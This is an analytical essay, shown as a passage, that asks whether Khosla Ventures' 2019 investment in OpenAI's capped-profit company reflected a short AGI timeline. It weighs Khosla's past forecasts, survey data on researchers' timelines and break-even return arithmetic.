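# Khosla Ventures' 2019 investment in OpenAI as a bet on AI timelines

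## What Khosla Ventures bought from OpenAI in 2019

In 2019 Khosla Ventures became the first venture capital firm to invest in OpenAI, putting in a reported $50 million. OpenAI was then a research laboratory of about 100 people with no commercial product. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many people have credited the venture firm's founder, Vinod Khosla, with foreseeing powerful AI long before other investors did. Does the investment show that he expected it soon, and was he right?

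"Soon" is a claim about an AI timeline, which is a person's view of when AI will reach a stated level, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI needed investors because of scaling, which means improving AI models by training them with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

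### Why a nonprofit went looking for investors

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It took in about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, according to tax returns described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The returns are exhibits in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure. Much of what the public knows about these years comes from that lawsuit.

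In 2017 the lab was training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and found that it kept improving with more computing power. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that this work led it to believe that computing power was a key to AGI and would cost billions of dollars a year. Sutskever, then research director, wrote to Musk and Brockman in July 2017 that the lab should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as it could, and that AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. By 2018 the founders estimated that developing AGI would cost $10 billion, about 300 times the nonprofit's 2017 income.

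Sutskever's email, one of a set that OpenAI (2024) published in answer to Musk, also gave a timeline. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment would use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take two to four years more. His fastest schedule therefore put AGI at 2023 to 2025. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had some interest in donating and a great deal in investing. So the people who later sold stakes in OpenAI had short timelines and used them in their pitch. Brockman did not name his listeners in the passage, so it isn't evidence that Khosla was among them or believed what they heard.

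The lab had counted on donations from Musk, who pledged $1 billion but ultimately gave roughly $38 million (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘He wanted to be CEO’*). He withheld his quarterly $5 million in August 2017, during negotiations over who would control a planned for-profit company, and left the board in February 2018. Altman testified that the lab was then running "on a shoestring" and that in 2018 it raised just under $50 million of the $100 million it had hoped for (Lopatto 2026). That money came as gifts from Gabe Newell of the games company Valve and others, and its similarity in size to Khosla's investment seems to be a coincidence.

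Khosla gave a blunter account to the editor Alyson Shontell in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). He said Musk committed a billion dollars and then reneged because he wanted to run OpenAI "like a private fiefdom". In his telling, Altman had to look elsewhere, and "there was no other source." Khosla added that he "wasn't privy" to those battles, which came before his investment, and that his account should be taken with a grain of salt.

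The emails support his account of the dispute over control. Musk wrote in September 2017 that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The claim that there was no other source of money is harder to accept. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, an associate who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, wrote to him that the first funding round would probably come largely from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn.

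### What OpenAI LP offered an investor

OpenAI could not raise billions in gifts, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. So it created OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI announced the new company on 11 March 2019 and described it as "capped-profit" (OpenAI, 2019). Most of the staff moved into it.

LP stands for limited partnership, a business in which a general partner is in charge and limited partners have a financial share without running anything. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. Venture firms also use "limited partners" for their own backers, the institutions and people whose money they invest. From here on, the term means the backers of Khosla Ventures.

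Investors in OpenAI LP accepted unusual terms. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if the investor lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any decision to pay investors. OpenAI also announced that it was willing to avoid a race by merging with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors then got less or nothing. Altman wrote in a 2022 draft message to Musk that the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

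First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said the risks justified the multiple and expected to offer later investors a lower one.

OpenAI was vague about where profits would come from, but a buyer could hope for a return without AGI. OpenAI did write that it was working on technology and "not commercial products", and that it hoped to settle how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI." Read literally, this made the investment a bet on AGI alone, and anyone who bought must have expected AGI within a tolerable wait. But the term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018 included a summary of planned revenue and of ways to commercialise the technology. In the covering email, Altman wrote that he might want equity himself if OpenAI failed to build AGI but was going to build something else of value.

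The same term sheet opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that investors could lose their capital and see no return. It advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Further down, it stated that the partnership might never make a profit and had no obligation to. OpenAI mentioned in its March 2019 announcement that its investor paperwork began with "big purple boxes", so Khosla Ventures almost certainly received this warning or one much like it.

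### The price and the ceiling

OpenAI gave no amounts in the announcement. The figures in circulation came out years later, mostly from Khosla. He gave the $50 million figure on stage at a startup competition in San Francisco on 1 December 2023, according to *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* (Mathews, 2023). The same day, the news site The Information published a profile of him that put the stake at 5%. The $1 billion valuation comes from the 2026 interview with Fortune, in which Shontell asked him to confirm both the valuation and the $50 million, and he said yes.

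The numbers are consistent, since $50 million is 5% of $1 billion. If the $1 billion was the value before the new money came in, the share would be a little under 4.8%. This consistency is weak confirmation, because anyone with two of the figures can calculate the third.

With them the ceiling is simple to calculate:

- Most that Khosla Ventures could receive: 100 × $50 million = $5 billion.
- Company value at which a 5% stake is worth that much: $5 billion ÷ 0.05 = $100 billion.

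The second calculation doesn't depend on the size of the investment. Any investor who bought in at a $1 billion valuation with a 100-times cap would reach the cap at a $100 billion valuation, whether they invested $5 million or $500 million. This assumes that the investor's percentage stake stays the same, but it usually shrinks as the company sells new stakes to later investors. If Khosla's 5% had shrunk to 2.5%, OpenAI would have had to be worth $200 billion before the cap took effect.

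Past that point, further success by OpenAI earned the firm nothing more. With an undiluted stake, the firm would have received $5 billion whether OpenAI was worth $100 billion or $10 trillion. OpenAI expected to reach the cap if it succeeded. That July, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reported that OpenAI considered AGI certain to be worth many times the cap. Accepting the cap was a concession for a venture investor, because one enormous winner can pay for many failures. Khosla's most famous winner, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks, returned about 2,500 times the money, by Shontell's figure. The cap stayed in force until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced capped returns with ordinary stock.

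### 2018 or 2019, nonprofit or company

Accounts of the deal disagree about when it happened. Khosla Ventures' portfolio page, *OpenAI*, gives the year as 2019, as did Khosla on stage in 2023. According to a news report carried by the brokerage Webull, he said in a 2025 podcast interview that he made his decision in 2018, after Musk had missed his commitments. Bergman, in *OpenAI backer Vinod Khosla on why all the executive departures*, dated both the new structure and the investment to 2018.

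The records are consistent with both of Khosla's dates. The firm could have decided to invest in the second half of 2018 and made the investment early in 2019. Altman was circulating the term sheet by the end of August 2018, and OpenAI registered the partnership in Delaware on 19 September, about six months before announcing it. Khosla Ventures had committed by 11 March 2019, when OpenAI named it among its investors.

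A few months' difference in when Khosla decided to invest matters because it limits what he could have seen. OpenAI released GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models, in mid-2018. That December, Altman told Musk that language work was progressing fast, and that he hoped to have a system that could write short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year. Anyone who decided to invest in 2018 would have done so before seeing either.

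Khosla Ventures invested in OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, wrongly described the money as going into "a nonprofit with no clear commercial model", and Khosla himself told Shontell that he had invested in a company that was a nonprofit. Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*, came closer, calling Khosla the first venture capital investor when OpenAI switched away from being a nonprofit. The mistake is easy to make because the nonprofit controlled the company, but it makes the deal sound like charity, when Khosla Ventures held a claim worth up to $5 billion.

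Khosla Ventures did not take part in Microsoft's July 2019 investment of $1 billion, which was twenty times Khosla's amount. OpenAI told Kahn that the Microsoft deal was separate from the first round and declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. OpenAI had said in March that the first round's investors included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, "among others". Khosla's description of himself as the first venture investor in OpenAI is consistent with that list, since a charitable foundation is not a venture firm.

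### A large cheque, lightly checked

Khosla said in 2023, and again in 2026, that this was the largest initial investment he had made in 40 years "by a factor of two". He is the only source for that comparison. If it is right, none of his earlier initial investments exceeded about $25 million. Venture firms often put more into a company in later rounds, so he may well have had larger total sums invested elsewhere. Still, the investment was such a departure from his habit that he sent his limited partners a letter of apology about it.

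The size of the cheque suggests strong conviction, but not that Khosla had studied the terms closely. He called the deal "almost impossible to diligence", meaning that the usual checks hardly worked on a company with such an odd structure. After the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Khosla told The Information that he had invested without considering that the board, not Altman, controlled the company. "I probably should have worried about it," he said, as quoted by Mathews. "But I didn't." He had relied on his relationship with Altman. Since he overlooked the board's control, which was one of the main points of OpenAI's announcement, he probably did not base the $50 million on a careful estimate of when AGI would come.

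## What Khosla said he expected, and when

Khosla had been writing and talking about AI for seven years before OpenAI announced the deal, so his expectations don't have to be inferred from the size of the investment. A few of his statements are dated forecasts, claims that something will happen by a stated time, which can later be checked. Most are directional claims that something will happen, or that a trend will continue, with no date attached. For example, "computers will replace most doctors" is a directional claim, and adding "by 2034" would make it a dated forecast. An investor who made only directional claims may deserve credit for picking the right technology, but not for timing it.

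Khosla gave nearly all his explanations of the deal after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Before then, he didn't know how his bet would turn out.

### Doctors and teachers

In a January 2012 TechCrunch essay, *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, Khosla argued that medical software would begin by offering second opinions and eventually replace the average doctor. He thought second opinions might come in three or seven years, and software that amplifies a doctor's understanding in five or ten. Within 10 to 15 years he expected to get an opinion from his phone "far more accurate" than the average physician's, provided that investment continued and the American Medical Association didn't block it. He expected the best 10 or 20% of doctors to still have work for at least two decades.

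He was vaguer about schools. In *Will We Need Teachers or Algorithms?* (2012), he asked whether software could take over the usual work of both professions "within a decade or two or three". He added that predictions about timing are always far off, because technologists overestimate the near term and underestimate the long term. Because he posed this as a question and gave a range of 10 to 30 years, it is hard to show that he was wrong.

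Khosla told Albergotti in 2023 that these essays were "my 25-year forecast", though neither essay contains that figure. Twenty-five years is longer than most of the periods he gave in 2012. Counted from that year, it gives the forecast until 2037 to come true.

Neither essay is about AGI. Khosla thought medicine was a relatively easy target. He wrote that with enough data, 90% of diagnosis would be easier for a computer than the quiz show Jeopardy, which IBM's Watson had won the year before.

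### Machine judgement in "10, 20 years"

Khosla came closest to dating AGI in an interview with Fareed Zakaria, which CNN (2014) broadcast on 30 November 2014. "10, 20 years from now, there will be very few areas, maybe none," he said, in which human judgement is better than machine judgement. His examples were medicine, driving and legal research. Machines like that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, so he was forecasting AGI or something very near it, though he didn't use the term. But this was one remark in a short interview, and it gave a ten-year range rather than a specific date.

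Four days after the interview, Mitra (2014) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Over Engineering, Zombie-Filled Planet* that Khosla expected technology to make doctors and lawyers obsolete in 50 years, and stressed that he did not mean 20. The transcript shows that Mitra was wrong. Khosla had "zero doubt" that computers would do 80% of doctors' work in 20 years. He gave the 50 years for an "era of abundance", with enough goods and services for everyone and much less need to work. On an optimistic view, he said, even this might take only 20 or 30.

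Khosla was more guarded in print. In a 2014 Forbes essay on machine learning and income disparity, he wrote that machines "may soon" exceed human judgement and that great abundance was possible within 50 years. He called these ideas "mere speculations" and gave no date for AGI. His firm's website carries the essay under the headline *The Case for Intelligent Failure to Invent the Future*.

### "Speculation, not prediction"

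In October 2017, Khosla said in Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)*, "I call everything I write speculation, not prediction." His undated slide deck, *2030: 20% doctor included?*, has a year in its title but describes itself as an exercise in speculation and musings.

Yet in the same Xconomy interview he said he would "stick with the forecast" he had made for medicine. He based it on mobile phones, which had gone through seven generations between his 20-pound car phone and the iPhone. He said each generation of a technology takes two to three years, so seven take 14 to 21. He therefore expected a change of that size in medicine to take 20 years, "give or take 10", and thought medicine was still in its first generation.

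He gave Xconomy no date for AI in general, saying only that machines had a chance of doing much better than people at anything that requires judgement, except perhaps where training data is scarce. In his essay *AI: Scary for the Right Reasons*, from the same year, he suspected that AI would take more than a decade to materially affect income disparity, and that the need to rethink capitalism might be "many decades away".

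The best evidence of what Khosla expected at the time of the deal should be his public talk with Altman on 21 May 2019, ten weeks after the announcement. According to Khosla Ventures' description of *A Glimpse into the Future* (2019), they discussed the difference between AI and AGI and what AGI would be able to do. The description includes no dates, and no transcript seems to be available.

Counting forward from the day he spoke or wrote gives the following dates.

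| Said in | What would happen | His timing | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 (essay on doctors) | A phone gives better medical opinions than the average physician | 10–15 years | 2022–2027 |
| January 2012 (essay on teachers) | Doctors and teachers are no longer needed in their traditional roles | One, two or three decades | 2022–2042 |
| November 2014 (CNN) | Computers do 80% of doctors' work | 20 years | 2034 |
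| November 2014 (CNN) | Machine judgement beats human judgement almost everywhere | 10–20 years | 2024–2034 |
| October 2017 (Xconomy) | Medicine changes as much as phones did in seven generations | 20 years, give or take 10 | 2027–2047 |

Only the fourth row is about AI in general. His predicted dates for medicine got later, from 2022–2027 in the first essay to about 2037 in the last interview. The predicted events differ, so he may not have changed his mind. But these dates don't suggest that his timelines were getting shorter as the OpenAI deal approached, and his timelines may have been getting longer.

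### What he remembered after ChatGPT

Since ChatGPT's release, Khosla has often described what he was thinking in 2018, and he has been modest about how well he had predicted the timing. In a talk that Forbes recorded in April 2024, he said he had long believed in AI "as a directional trend" but "had no idea what the timing would be". That December he told Joaquin (*If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, 2024) that he had been convinced an "inflection point in AI capability" was coming, but again said he had had no idea when.

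Khosla gave time ranges in later accounts. In Masters of Scale's *Investing in the age of AI, part 1*, a 2025 podcast, he said he hadn't known whether the breakthroughs would take three years or ten. He told Bansal (2026), in *Vinod Khosla’s Warning for India’s IT Industry*, that it "didn't matter" whether AI came in two years or ten. Counted from 2018, those ranges cover 2020 to 2028, which includes ChatGPT's release in 2022. But he gave them after ChatGPT was already out, and he may have meant little more by them than "sooner or later". They are also about breakthroughs, a much lower bar than AGI. ChatGPT was a breakthrough, but it could not do most intellectual work as well as people.

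Khosla's admission that he had no date is fairly credible, because it takes credit away from him and fits what he told Xconomy in 2017. Ten years may still have been his outer limit. He told Bansal that he is always asking what unexpected thing will be "hugely disruptive 10 years from now." If he asked that about OpenAI, he expected something big by about 2028.

On other points, Khosla remembers being more confident than he was in writing at the time. He told Albergotti that he could see clearly in 2014 that AI would produce most media. In his 2014 essay, he wrote only that machines might beat people at music and fiction, "without speculating on what is probable".

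Khosla's letter of apology to his limited partners could show what he expected before he knew the outcome. He says it is the only such letter he has sent in the firm's 20 years. In the podcast he recalled telling them that the investment made no sense, since OpenAI had no product, business or revenue plan, and that the firm would make it anyway. He told Joaquin that the letter also called the investment large and high-risk, and that he didn't ask for permission. In his 2026 interview with Fortune he remembered admitting "how foolhardy this looks". None of these paraphrases includes a date for AGI or anything else. The text doesn't appear to be public, and in June 2026 Khosla told Bansal that he "should probably tweet it".

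### Talent, China and Altman

Most of Khosla's other reasons for investing don't depend on an AI timeline. One was talent. He told Albergotti that the best people from every university were going into AI, though he didn't know which of their new models would be the big jump. Another was that the technology would be big if it worked, which he told Joaquin "wasn't a mystery."

In the podcast he compared the decision with his investment in Juniper. In 1996 he had seen that use of TCP/IP, the internet's communication protocol, was growing exponentially, while nearly every telephone company he spoke to said it would never use the protocol in public networks. He said he had tracked AI's "exponential curve" in the same way and watched it catch up with human performance, but he didn't say what he had measured. If he had extended that curve to a target, he would have had a timeline, but he says he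 had none.

He also wanted a Western rival to Google and Baidu, the Chinese search company. Baidu had a laboratory near Google's headquarters and, he told Fortune, was overpaying to hire Google's best people. This is the best documented of his reasons, because he had published the worry before the deal. In the 2017 essay he warned that China was determined to acquire AI, and that technology would flow only out of the United States because Western laboratories published their results. He mentioned OpenAI there as the maker of a platform on which someone might train propaganda bots. Seeing AI as a race implies that he thought someone could win it within a century, but he could have held this view with either 10 or 30 years in mind.

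Khosla also praised Altman, telling Fortune that he "has great values" and citing as evidence that, as far as Khosla knew, Altman had taken no equity in OpenAI. He told Bansal that he had been very confident in the team, and that there were few others to choose from. His partner Samir Kaul gave less detail in Fortune's *OpenAI's first VC backer Khosla Ventures weighs in on the future* (2023): "We made a bet. And it was a large bet for us."

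### Did he foresee scaling?

Khosla told Albergotti it was clear that AI was "going to become expensive", and that Google and the Chinese could afford it. That doesn't show he believed in scaling, which made OpenAI's later models so capable. He could have expected costs to rise without believing that more computing power, data and parameters would reliably produce better models. Before the deal he wrote mostly about data, which he called "the key ingredient" in his essay on doctors, although he also imagined servers 10 to 100 times as powerful as Nvidia's.

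The published evidence in 2018 supported the point about cost better than the point about reliable improvement. In May of that year, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* showed that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. That growth doesn't show how much the models improved as a result. GPT-2, which had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1 and could write several coherent paragraphs, came out in February 2019. If the firm committed in 2018, as Khosla told Bansal, he decided before the public saw GPT-2.

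Stronger evidence came in January 2020, ten months after OpenAI announced the deal, with the paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When data and computing power were not the bottleneck, loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of N cut the loss by about 5%. Similar rules held for data and computing power. Developers could now estimate how much a larger model would reduce the loss before training it. Researchers at Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, but Khosla doesn't cite them in any of these interviews.

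In his April 2024 talk, Khosla described 2018 as a time when "the attention paper was out" but its implications were not yet visible. He meant the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind the GPT models. He seems to have backed the field before he knew which method would work.

### Earlier than the researchers, later than the founders

In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. The range Khosla gave in 2014 ended in 2034, about 27 years before the researchers' 50% date.

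Part of that gap comes from definitions. Researchers in the survey estimated when unaided machines could do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers, while Khosla was talking about judgement. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the even-odds date was 122 years away. Still, wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and Khosla's timeline was probably much shorter than the typical researcher's.

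Khosla was not ahead of the people he funded in his expectations for AI, since Sutskever and Brockman of OpenAI were already prepared by January 2018 to argue that AGI might arrive within ten years.

Researchers' forecasts later moved closer to Khosla's. In a survey from the summer of 2022, their even-odds date was still about 2060, barely changed in six years. In the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. Khosla had given his much shorter range in 2014, before anyone had built a transformer.

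## What a $50 million stake can show about expected dates

No known forecast by Khosla from around the time of the deal gives a date for AGI, so people who credit him with good timing have to argue from the investment itself. They reason that nobody would put the largest initial investment of a 40-year career into an AGI laboratory without expecting AGI soon. The return cap set his maximum gain, so that reasoning can be tested with simple arithmetic.

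### The same stake fits many timelines

An investment's break-even probability is the lowest chance of success at which it is worth making, given its payoff, the wait and the return the investor requires. In the simplest version of Khosla's deal, OpenAI either pays him the full 100 times his money after t years or pays nothing. If the chance of success is p, each dollar brings back 100 × p dollars on average. An investor who requires a return of r a year needs that average to be at least (1 + r)^t dollars. The break-even probability is therefore:

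p = (1 + r)^t / 100

The returns on Khosla's other funds are a rough guide to r. The University of California's *Private Equity Investments as of June 30, 2024* (2024) lists four of these funds, which began between 2009 and 2014 and had earned 23.1%, 19.0%, 18.4% and 3.8% a year after fees. Each figure averages a fund's winners and losers, as r should. The table uses 20% for r, and 12% for an investor who would accept a lower return.

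| Years until payment | Break-even probability at 20% a year | Break-even probability at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 15.4% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 95% | 17% |

An investor who required a 20% annual return could have bought the stake because he saw a 4% chance that OpenAI would pay in full in 2026, or a 16% chance that it would do so in 2034. The first investor might still have thought AGI would most likely take until 2060. The investment is inconsistent only with expecting both a long wait and low odds. At 20%, a 25-year wait makes sense only for someone almost certain of success, and a slightly longer wait never makes sense. At 12%, the limit is about 40 years.

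In 2014, Khosla gave CNN a range of 2024 to 2034, which is five to 15 years after the deal. If the required return is 20% a year, the break-even probability rises from 2.5% to 15.4% over that range. The stake is compatible with every year in the range, so it can't narrow it.

The formula simplifies the real deal. For example, it leaves out the possibility of moderate success. If OpenAI became worth $10 billion, an undiluted stake would return ten times the money. An investor who saw a 20% chance of that after seven years would have needed only a 1.6% chance of the full payout, instead of 3.6%.

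Dilution makes the full payout harder to reach. Sequoia Capital's share of Airbnb had shrunk from 20% to around 13% by 2018, according to Axios' *Venture capital's stakes are getting much higher* (2018). Khosla could also sell early, in which case t would be the wait for a buyer, which might be much shorter than the wait for AGI.

### "Almost doesn't matter"

In March 2023 Khosla told Albergotti what he and Altman had in common as backers of both AI and nuclear fusion. In such work, he said, "the probability of success almost doesn't matter", because the investor can lose only the money he put in, while success would transform the world. If he thought about OpenAI this way in 2018, he didn't need an expected date, and nobody can infer one from the size of his investment.

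Financially, the remark goes too far for this deal, because it works best when the payoff has no ceiling. If OpenAI could have returned 2,500 times the money, as Juniper reportedly did, a 0.14% chance of success after seven years would have been enough for an investor who required a 20% annual return. The cap raised the necessary chance to 3.6%. Lengthening the wait from seven years to 15 makes the break-even probability more than four times as high.

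But Khosla was also counting the benefit to society, which the formula omits. Lichtenberg describes Khosla's reasons for the OpenAI investment as "less financial than geopolitical". An investor who valued a Western rival to Baidu for its own sake could accept worse odds or a longer wait, although Khosla's limited partners might not have agreed.

### A buyer, a founder or a product

An investor who cared only about money could have bought the stake without expecting AGI during the life of his fund. Venture funds eventually have to return their limited partners' money. The University of California puts the typical time to wind up a partnership at 10 to 14 years, or 2028 to 2032 for a fund begun in 2018. By then Khosla would need a buyer for his shares, who would only have to believe that OpenAI was valuable.

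Other OpenAI investors have looked for such exits. In 2026 the venture firm Thrive Capital was selling part of its stake, according to The Next Web's *Thrive Capital's first investor letter*. That August, *Lightspeed's continuation fund* (Dina, 2026) reported that another firm, Lightspeed, was seeking $600 million for a continuation fund to hold its shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies. Such a fund buys investments from the firm that manages it so that earlier backers can cash out. Neither plan requires anyone to agree that AGI has arrived. But both came after OpenAI had become famous, and in 2019 Khosla couldn't count on finding a buyer.

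He may also have been backing Altman more than any view of the future. Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, discussed venture capital in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* on 28 January 2019, six weeks before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. He called it a misconception that venture capitalists are "smart visionaries who know exactly what's going to happen in the world". He said the way to do the job well was to find exceptionally talented people, back them and trust them to drift towards the right ideas.

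Khosla's reliance on his relationship with Altman fits that description. But Altman was talking about very young companies, which Y Combinator chose after ten-minute interviews, and he added that he did have strong views about where the world was going. Faith in a founder is a better explanation for Khosla's choice of OpenAI than for the size of his investment, which was twice his previous maximum.

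Another possibility is that he expected to make money from AI that fell well short of AGI. He told Joaquin he had figured that "if these technologies made a profit, then somehow we'd make a return". He was already looking elsewhere for profits from AI that didn't require AGI. He told Albergotti that his firm's 2017 fundraising deck used the term "synthetic media" for what image generators now produce. In about 2018 the firm invested in Splash, an Australian company whose founder wanted AI to compose, play and sing a top-ten hit.

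OpenAI said it hoped to delay returns until after AGI, which counts against this explanation. But an experienced investor might have expected a laboratory with large computing bills to start selling something sooner.

### What the size of the cheque adds

The break-even formula gives the same answer for $5,000 as for $50 million, so the size of the investment is separate evidence. How large a commitment it was for Khosla depends on which fund made it, and no public record seems to settle that. In March 2018, Marinova (2018) reported in *Term Sheet* that the firm was raising $1.4 billion across two funds. Of that, $400 million was for a seed fund, which invests in the youngest companies, leaving about $1 billion for the other. KANDO's database entry *Khosla Ventures VI LP* also lists a $1 billion target for the firm's main 2018 fund.

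Khosla Ventures labels OpenAI an "Early" investment on its website and uses "Seed" for others, so the main fund probably bought the stake. If that fund met its target, Khosla put about 5% of it into OpenAI, and the stake would have returned five times the whole fund if it reached the cap on its returns.

The firm's main fund was about as large in 2011, when it closed at $1.05 billion (Primack, 2011, *Notes on the Khosla Ventures fundraise*). So Khosla doubled his previous maximum without a much bigger fund to draw on, which is good evidence of unusual confidence. He attributed the investment's size to his initial conviction when he discussed it on stage (Fortune, 2023), although by then he knew how well the investment had turned out.

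With so much at stake, Khosla should also have wanted better than break-even odds. A fund that split its money equally among 20 investments, each with an independent 3.6% chance of paying 100 times, would on average satisfy an investor who requires 20% a year for seven years. But it would lose everything almost half the time. Few limited partners would tolerate that, so Khosla presumably thought OpenAI's chances were higher than 3.6%.

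The formula's p also covers more than the arrival of AGI. If the payoff depended on AGI, OpenAI had to build it before richer rivals did, and its board then had to pay the investors. Suppose Khosla saw a one-in-four chance that both would happen if AGI arrived. To justify a 15-year wait at 20%, he would have needed to think AGI was about 62% likely by 2034.

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2025. The break-even probability for payment in 2025 is 3%, so an investor who shared this view had to believe that, if the technology arrived by then, there was a 30% chance that OpenAI would build it and pay in full. If later success also counts, and the researchers' probability rises evenly from 10% in 2025 to 50% in 2061, the required chance falls to about 19%. Both figures are high for a laboratory of 100 people competing with Google. If Khosla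 saw the stake purely as a bet on AGI, he probably had a shorter timeline than most researchers, or else an exceptionally high opinion of OpenAI.

The limited life of a fund supports the same conclusion, because a payoff in 2045 is of little use to a fund that should wind up by 2032. But Khosla's backers sometimes wait longer than the usual term. By mid-2024, after 15 years, his 2009 seed fund had paid the University of California only $3.6 million on the $17.1 million it had put in, and the remaining holdings, worth $22.6 million, had not been paid out. His 2011 main fund had done far better, paying out $179 million on $59 million, but it also still held unsold investments after 13 years.

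The investment suggests that Khosla saw a real chance of OpenAI becoming enormously valuable within 10 or 15 years. It indicates when he expected AGI only if he thought OpenAI needed AGI to become that valuable, and he could have invested without believing that.

### One win from a maker of long-odds bets

Even if Khosla had a short timeline, the investment's success would be weak evidence of how good his timelines are in general. He makes many investments that he expects to fail. *The Radical Provocateur*, an online profile of him, describes his preferred ideas as having failure rates above 90%. A firm that makes 30 independent investments, each with a 5% chance of enormous success, has a 79% chance of at least one such success. People then credit the investor with foresight and forget the other investments.

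Khosla also backed KiOR, a company that set out to turn wood chips into petrol. According to the profile, KiOR used up more than $600 million of capital, brought in $2.3 million of revenue and went bankrupt in 2014. An industry observer quoted in the profile judged many of Khosla's early assumptions about biofuels, energy storage and solar power "wrong or at least mistimed". Khosla put conviction and money behind KiOR too, but nobody treats that investment as evidence of when cheap biofuel would arrive.

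Khosla singled out OpenAI with a record first cheque before he knew the result, which makes luck a less complete explanation for his success. But one success can't show that a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events to which he gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking that would require many forecasts with stated odds, including the failures, and Khosla doesn't seem to have published odds for his investments.

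Khosla would have had to write down a year, a probability and a definition of success for the investment to count as a bet on a date. A line in his letter to limited partners would have been enough, such as "a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 AI can do most intellectual work as well as people". He could also have made a bet that expired worthless if AGI came late. The stake in OpenAI had no expiry date, and its returns were capped at 100 times the investment whether success came in 2026 or 2046.

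## The stake and Khosla's forecasts after ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. From that spring to November 2026, the company's value rose more than fortyfold. Over roughly the same period, Khosla brought forward his main forecast about jobs by 18 years. The investment's return and the accuracy of his forecasts need to be judged separately, because accurate dates are neither necessary nor sufficient for an investor to make money.

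### From $29 billion to $1.25 trillion

| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $27–29 billion | Sale of about $300 million of shares |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $6.6 billion funding round |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $40 billion round led by SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Restructuring |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $122 billion round |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion (reported) | $11 billion raised, with up to $9 billion more expected |

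The figures for April 2023 and March 2025 come from an anonymous web page, *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026). OpenAI (2026) itself announced the $852 billion valuation. The latest figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

An undiluted 5% stake would have reached its $5 billion ceiling when OpenAI was worth $100 billion, which happened some time between April 2023 and October 2024. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed the price investors paid in October 2024 partly to ChatGPT's large customer base and partly to OpenAI's promise of a new structure that would remove the ceiling. OpenAI still expected to lose about $5 billion that year.

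### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned five days later. Mathews wrote that if Altman had stayed out, venture investors' shares could easily have become worthless. Khosla later admitted he had overlooked this danger.

Khosla campaigned publicly for Altman's return. He told Rajvanshi (2024), in *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*, that he had been "very vocal" about removing the directors who had fired Altman. He called them "religious bigots" and linked them to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. But he didn't think he had been "the pivotal person" in bringing Altman back.

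If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have kept building similar models at a similar pace. Khosla would have been just as right about the technology, but his firm would have owned a share of a company that had lost its staff. Anyone who infers his foresight from his profit is also crediting him for the outcome of those five days.

### How the cap ended

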